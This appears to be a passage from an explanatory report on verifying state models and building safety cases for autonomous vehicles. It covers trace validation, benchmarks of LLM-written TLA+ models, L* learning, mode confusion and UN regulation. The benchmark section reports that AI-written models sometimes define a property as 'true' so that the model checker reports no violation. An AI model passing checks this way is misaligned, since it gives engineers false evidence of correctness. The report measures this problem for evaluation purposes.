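In *conformance testing*, the engineer generates test cases from the model, as Helwer suggests. For the repaired shuttle, one test is to request a start and then open the door. In the model, the shuttle cannot depart until the door closes, so a real shuttle that moves off with the door open fails the test.

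*Trace validation* checks the model against recorded runs of the system. Programmers add logging statements to the code, and a model checker searches for a path through the model that matches each log. If no path matches, the point where the match fails shows where the code and the model diverge, and somebody has to work out which is wrong.

A model that allows every transition matches every log, so matching the logs is not enough to show that a model is accurate. *SysMoBench* (Cheng, Tang and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests AI-written models against invariants as well as logs. A model tends to break the invariants if it allows too much, and it fails to match logs of real behaviour if it allows too little. Neither test can detect that a model omits a possible run if nobody has recorded that run.

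In *Specula* (2026), AI agents, using Claude Opus 4.8 by default, wrote TLA+ models of 48 open-source systems, including the databases MongoDB and ScyllaDB, and found 249 bugs. All of them could be reproduced in the code, so none was just an error in the model. The figure doesn't show how many bugs the models missed.

In November 2026 Antithesis, a company that sells software testing, went further and added proofs. Its engineers studied two widely used implementations of Raft, a protocol that lets a group of servers agree on the order of their commands. Mathematicians and engineers had proved the protocol itself correct long before, but implementations change and extend it. Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) describes the procedure:

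1. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote a TLA+ model of each implementation from its code.
2. The engineers compared the models with logs of test runs, searched them with a model checker and tried to prove them safe. Each of these steps exposed bugs in the code or gaps in the models.
3. They corrected both until the proofs succeeded and every test run matched its model.

The proofs establish, among other things, that the servers never elect two leaders for the same term. They cover only the corrected designs and the features included in the models. People chose those features and reviewed the safety properties by hand. The evidence that the code matches the model still comes from test runs, so the two could differ in a rare sequence of events that never occurred in testing. Antithesis has an interest in showing that its product can provide this evidence, but it has published the models and proofs for others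 to examine.

### How well language models write state models

How well a language model writes a state model depends heavily on what it is given, and a written description alone is usually not enough. In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) had two language models write TLA+ models from descriptions, then compared each one with a human-written model. A model failed if it allowed behaviour that the human-written model ruled out, or ruled out behaviour that the human-written model allowed. On 90 tasks, Claude Opus 4.8 was correct 38.4% of the time and GPT-5 10.9%.

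The score also depends on the grading. When the same team graded the same outputs with the property names from the human-written model, Opus's score dropped to 31.8%, mostly because some of the names never appeared in the descriptions. That method also accepted some wrong models. An AI-written model can define a property as "true", and the model checker then reports no violation.

Such empty successes are common. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of correct models in one set of outputs fell from 10.0% to 1.7% once the graders also required real behaviour and a property that could fail. The best language model in that test, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but correct TLA+ only 16% of the time.

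When large language models produce state machines, the errors tend to be in the guards and actions. *Structure- and Event-Driven Frameworks for State Machine Modeling with Large Language Models* (Abdulkarim, Boyd and colleagues, 2026) tested models on eight problems from a university course, using UML, the standard diagram language of software engineering. It measured the results by F1 score, which is 1 only if the machine contains every required element and nothing else. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best overall score, 0.70, but it is an old model and its results don't indicate what current models can do. It scored 0.90 for states, 0.75 for transitions, 0.56 for guards and 0.16 for the actions attached to transitions. The low score for guards is a concern for safety engineers, since the fault in the original shuttle was a single missing condition in a guard.

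Even with the source code, it can be hard to write a model that matches the system. In tests by Cheng and colleagues, four leading language models of 2025 described a simple lock almost perfectly, but on a Raft implementation, the best result matched only 15.4% of the code's actions to the logs without errors. An article for SIGOPS, a society of operating-systems researchers, distinguishes describing a textbook protocol from describing how a particular program carries it out. Language models tend to describe the textbook protocol. According to a summary on daily.dev, leading language models averaged about 46% for conformance in the tests behind that article, though their syntax was nearly perfect.

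Agents do much better when they can run the program and correct the model. In May 2026, AI Beat (2026) reported that such agents achieved full scores for conformance and invariants on the benchmark's current tasks. The results of *Specula* and Antithesis are consistent with this, because in both cases the AI's first draft was only a starting point. Engineers who use language models in this way should therefore focus on good logs and a careful list of properties, because these expose a bad draft.

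### Learning a model by experiment

If the code is unavailable, or is a neural network, software can try to learn the model from behaviour. Cheng and colleagues asked language models to do this from logs alone, and none of the resulting models passed the checks for running correctly. An older algorithm chooses its own experiments. Dana Angluin published it in 1987 under the name L*, and it relies on two kinds of question:

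- **Membership queries.** What does the system do after this sequence of inputs?
- **Equivalence queries.** Is this state machine correct? If not, which sequence shows the difference?

For example, a device might beep on every third press of its only button. The learner resets it and presses once, then twice, and gets no beep. These situations all look the same, so the learner proposes a machine with one state that never beeps. An equivalence query returns the counterexample "press, press, press". The learner now compares longer sequences and finds that from the start the device needs three presses to beep, after one press it needs two more, and after two presses it needs one more. These must be three different states. After the third press the device behaves as it did at the start, so the learner makes that press lead back to the first state and has the correct machine.

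For a machine with n states, L* makes at most n − 1 wrong proposals, and the number of membership queries grows only polynomially. But no one can answer the equivalence query for a real black box, so engineers replace it with conformance tests. If they tested only sequences of up to two presses, they would accept the machine that never beeps. If they know that the real system has at most k more states than the proposed machine, they can choose tests that are guaranteed to find any error, but the number of tests grows exponentially with k.

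The basic algorithm also needs a system that can be reset and always responds the same way to the same inputs. An LLM agent may respond differently each time, which is one reason ProbGuard estimates probabilities from recorded runs instead.

### When the operator expects another mode

A system can match its model exactly and still surprise its operator. This is called *mode confusion*, a recurring problem in aircraft whose autopilots have many modes. In *Using Model Checking to Help Discover Mode Confusions and Other Automation Surprises* (2002), John Rushby of SRI International showed that a model checker can search for it.

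Rushby's method uses two state models driven by the same events, one for the machine and one for what the operator believes about it. The model checker explores all reachable pairs of states and looks for one in which the operator expects something the machine will not do. These pairs form the same kind of product that SPIN builds, with the operator's expectations in place of the temporal-logic requirement.

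He applied it to a case from a NASA flight-simulator study of the MD-88 airliner. The crew had told the autopilot to climb to 5,000 feet and level off there:

| Event | Autopilot | What the pilot expects |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot sets the target altitude and starts the climb | Climbing, with altitude capture armed | The aircraft will level off at 5,000 feet |
| The aircraft approaches the target | Capturing the altitude; capture is no longer armed because it has begun | The same |
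| The pilot adjusts the rate of climb | Climbing at the new rate, with capture not armed | The same |

The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet while the captain wondered why capture hadn't armed. The autopilot had made only the transitions it was designed to make. The pilot believed that changing the rate of climb would not affect the target altitude. That is true during most of the climb, but not in the short period after capture begins. A tester could easily miss that period, but Rushby's model checker found the sequence automatically. The designer can then make the autopilot rearm itself, block the adjustment during capture, or at least announce the change.

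The operator's half of the model is the weak point. An engineer can write it from the training manual, but pilots simplify what they have learned and may do so in different ways. A model based on the manual could therefore match the machine in every state even though real pilots' understanding does not. Interviews and simulator sessions give a better basis. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle learned an automaton from a simulated operator, which suggests that part of the work could be automated.

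The operator model should also include inattention. In Tempe, the software suppressed braking for one second. In that state only the operator could brake in time, and the car had not alerted her to this. A search that combined this state with an operator who is looking away would have found the collision without assuming any fault in the car.

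## What can a safety case claim from a verified state model?

A manufacturer that has verified a model and tested how well it matches the vehicle still has to explain why these results show that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. It does this in a *safety case*, which *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The *claims* are statements about the system, such as "the vehicle doesn't drive into stationary obstacles". The *evidence* may be a proof, a test record or data from vehicles on the road, and the *argument* is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claims.

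Most safety case arguments are inductive, so the evidence makes a claim more likely without guaranteeing it. A proof guarantees its conclusion, but that conclusion is about the model. In the safety case, the proof therefore supports a conditional claim that the vehicle is safe if certain assumptions hold. Each assumption then becomes a claim that needs its own evidence.

### The braking claim and its assumptions

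Suppose the manufacturer of the braking vehicle wants to claim that, at speeds up to 15 m/s, it never drives into a stationary obstacle in its path. The original guard required a gap of 30 metres at that speed, but it assumed perfect sensors and brakes that deliver 5 m/s². To allow for errors, let b be the weakest braking rate, T the longest time the vehicle may drive on after a decision before the brakes take effect, τ the greatest age of a sensor reading, and e the largest fraction by which the measured gap exceeds the true one. The vehicle may then drive on only if

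measured gap ≥ (1 + e)(v(T + τ) + v²/(2b)).

With b = 4 m/s², T = 0.5 s, τ = 0.3 s and e = 5%, this comes to 42.1 metres at 15 m/s. If the sensor reports that gap, the true gap was at least 40.1 metres when it took the reading. The vehicle has covered up to 4.5 metres since then, which leaves the 35.6 metres that it needs with weak brakes. The braking proof then establishes the claim, provided that all these assumptions are true:

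| Assumption | Evidence for it | What could still break it |
|---|---|---|
| The brakes deliver at least 4 m/s² | Brake tests on wet roads with worn parts and a full load; records of hard stops in service | Ice, or a fault that shows only in full braking |
| The measured gap is at most 5% too large and 0.3 s old, and the speed never reads low | Comparison with reference instruments in varied light and weather | A scene unlike any in the tests |
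| The brakes take effect within 0.5 s of the last decision to drive on | Timing analysis of the computer; measured brake response | An overloaded processor |
| The obstacle stands still, and the sensors detect it before the measured gap falls below the guard's limit | Detection tests; a survey of sight lines on the permitted roads | A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van |
| The installed program applies this guard, only holds its speed or brakes, and is safe from interference by other software | Code generated with a proof; conformance tests; tests of memory protection | A hardware fault or an unchecked update |

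One assumption can depend on another that is left unstated. A 5% downhill slope reduces braking by about 0.5 m/s², so brakes that deliver 4.3 m/s² on a level wet road deliver only 3.8 m/s² on the hill. In the worst case, the vehicle would then hit the obstacle at about 3.3 m/s, although it had passed every test on level roads. The claim must therefore also state a maximum downhill slope, or the brake tests must include hills.

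The manufacturer can limit the estimated chance of a collision by adding up the chances that each assumption fails. If each of the five assumptions fails on at most one in 100,000 approaches to an obstacle, the chance of a collision is at most five in 100,000 per approach. This limit holds even if the failures are related, because a collision requires at least one of them. But someone has to justify the five figures, and the proof doesn't help with that. *Assessing a Safety Case*, a 2026 paper from SAE's library, accordingly judges how well the evidence supports each claim before it judges the whole case.

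### York's guidance

Hawkins and colleagues, at the University of York, organise the work into eight stages. The first defines the *operating context*, which covers what the system may do on its own, a model of the conditions it will work in, and the scenarios it will meet. Developers have to document and validate the conditions and scenarios, then argue that the context is good enough to support safe operation. In the braking example, developers should notice the hills at this stage.

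At the top level, the safety case contains one argument that the system is safe inside its operating context and another that it remains safe outside it. A proof that assumes braking of at least 4 m/s² supports only the first argument and does not cover an icy road. For ice, the manufacturer needs evidence that the vehicle recognises the boundary of its operating context, crosses it safely and has a strategy for keeping the risk low outside it.

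Verification results enter the safety case lower down, at each level of the design. For every safety requirement, the developers must provide direct evidence that the system meets it, show that a more detailed level of the design meets it, or both. They must also argue that the requirements are the right ones and that they have dealt with possible failures of the design. The general pattern doesn't prescribe a method, so the direct evidence can be a proof or a test.

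The July 2026 version revised the verification stage. Developers choose a strategy, prepare and justify the verification activities, carry them out, and present the results as an argument. The justification matters for formal methods because a model check that finishes without errors provides no evidence of safety if the engineer chose a requirement that can't fail.

The guidance covers only work done before deployment and doesn't deal specifically with groups of cooperating systems. It also assumes that someone has already decided what "sufficiently safe" means.

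### What the UN rules require

The June 2026 UN rules discussed earlier do apply after deployment. They exist in two parallel versions, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) record that both rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

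The safety case must show that the automated driving system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft rules, calls the safety case their "center of gravity" and notes that they set no quantitative performance requirements. The most detailed public account of the draft comes from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), an industry group that wanted the rules loosened. By its account, manufacturers must set out claims, arguments and evidence and obtain an independent review. An authority then assesses the case and may run its own confirmatory tests.

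Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. They also have to show that their simulations are credible, and the draft's requirements for this covered the qualifications of individual staff. A proposal of 10 June, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would make them document the scope and limitations of each set of simulation tools. The Alliance objected that the draft did not specify how many scenarios are sufficient, which it said would leave manufacturers with "an infinite test space".

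After deployment, manufacturers must monitor their vehicles and report to the authorities. Consumer Reports (2026) describes prompt notices of critical occurrences, short-term reports on serious events and periodic reports on wider trends. It also calls for American regulators to make manufacturers report the distance driven, because crash counts are hard to interpret without it. For the braking claim, the most useful data would come from hard stops that ended safely, since they can show the brakes weakening before anyone is hurt.

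Neither the Alliance's comments on validation and safety cases nor the summary in the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, mentions formal models, so the rules appear to allow a proof as evidence without requiring one. A proof could not replace the tests, because according to *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by another law firm, Shoosmiths, no single validation method is sufficient.

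A formal model could still help with one of the hardest requirements, that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". The Alliance calls this unachievable as an absolute rule because sensors can be obscured and other road users are unpredictable. Pek and colleagues' concept of legal safety is almost the same requirement, but it specifies what other road users may do, which separates the collisions a car causes from those it can't prevent. The manufacturer would still have to persuade the authority that the model's traffic rules match the law.

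Reviewing a safety case is also difficult. Consumer Reports warns that, without independent assessment, a safety case could become a document in which the manufacturer alone decides that its product is safe. The Alliance replies that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases as deeply as the draft envisaged. Machine-checked proofs would help a little, because a reviewer can rerun the checker and spend the time saved on the assumptions. Official guidance on what evidence the rules require is still in draft, and the UN working party aims for possible adoption in March 2027.

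### Can verification scale to a whole vehicle?

Joseph Sifakis, a founder of model checking, and David Harel, who invented statecharts, argue in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development* (2023) that autonomous systems are too complex for traditional model-based techniques. The paper continues their earlier work with Assaf Marron.

Sifakis and Harel point out that an autonomous vehicle must interpret ambiguous images, model surroundings it can only partly observe, choose among goals that may conflict, and cope with situations its designers never considered. The number of other road users and the connections between them also keep changing. Sifakis and Harel therefore consider it unrealistic to expect engineers to list the causes of danger and add countermeasures at the design stage, as traditional risk analysis requires. They see a shift towards assurance at run time, and they regard simulation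 and testing as the only realistic way to validate the system as a whole.

They favour a hybrid design that combines machine learning with model-based parts. They point out that testing needs models too, because a tester who wants to cover all the relevant situations must first define them. Existing theory doesn't yet provide a way to do this for autonomous systems.

Engineers who verify parts of a system can accept much of this. Fisher and his co-authors verify only an agent's choices for the same reason, and Kamali and colleagues state the assumptions under which their separate checks of a vehicle platoon can be combined. Assurance at run time still relies on formal models, as in shields and Pek and Althoff's safety layer. The safety layer limits the complexity by analysing only the traffic around the car at that moment.

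There is little evidence about whole systems on either side. Pek and Althoff's 127 test drives are among the strongest evidence for model-based safety, because a real car carried out the verified manoeuvres. But the proof behind them assumes that the sensors detect every obstacle. Even if the drives were a random sample of ordinary traffic, 127 without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an accident rate as high as one in 43 drives. The platoon's verified program left out its procedures for delayed messages. Nobody appears to have proved a complete self-driving car safe in open traffic, so Sifakis and Harel's doubts on this point remain.

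Testing covers the whole vehicle, including its perception, but it's hard to know when to stop. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found that practitioners still lack methods for judging whether their scenarios are sufficient, whether a simulation is fit for a particular claim, and what result is acceptable. Even close agreement between simulation and reality supports only a limited claim, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), because the claim also depends on which scenarios were chosen and which conditions were left untested.

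NASA's Remote Agent is a rare case in which engineers applied both testing and model checking to the same complex system. Testing exposed hundreds of bugs but missed the deadlock that later stopped the software in space. Model checking had already caught the same pattern of error in a neighbouring component. This supports using both methods, and gives little reason to think that testing a system makes exhaustively checking its components unnecessary.

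### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Sifakis (2026) argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* that an agent's trustworthiness depends on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, as well as on its behaviour. This objection applies to testing as much as to proof. For example, one car might stop at a crossing because it recognises a pedestrian, and another because it mistakes her shadow for a pothole. Both would pass a test that records only whether the car stops, but the second may not stop on a cloudy day.

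For programmed agents, the method of Fisher and his co-authors partly answers Sifakis's question about the agent's reasons by checking which beliefs lead to which intentions. Agents built on language models are harder to check because, as *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents through Ontologies, Knowledge Graphs and Agent Memory Management* (2026) points out, they lack the explicit models that model checking needs. Soteria checks plans and tool calls instead, and had no violations in its tests. This result covers a whole system, but the system is digital and its designers wrote the rules. It also leaves Sifakis's question open.

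### How much testing a proof can save

Sifakis gives a failure rate of about 10⁻⁸ per hour as the standard for safety-critical systems, and writes that AI components alone can't currently guarantee it. Testing alone can't demonstrate it before deployment either, because showing it with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure. A fleet of 10,000 cars driving day and night would need more than three years to log those hours, and a major software update could make the earlier hours irrelevant.

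A proof makes some of this testing more efficient, because engineers can learn about its assumptions much faster than about accidents. Every hard stop measures braking strength, whereas an hour without a collision reveals very little about how close the vehicle came to one. But the total failure rate can stay below 10⁻⁸ per hour only if the five assumptions together fail no more often than that, or if other safeguards catch the failures. No realistic test can show that a camera is that reliable.

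Manufacturers can combine components to make failures rarer. If two sensors each miss one obstacle in 10,000 and their errors are independent, they will both miss the same obstacle only once in 100 million. A state model can show that the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, but not that the errors are independent. Fog might blind both sensors at once, so the safety case would need a further claim about fog.
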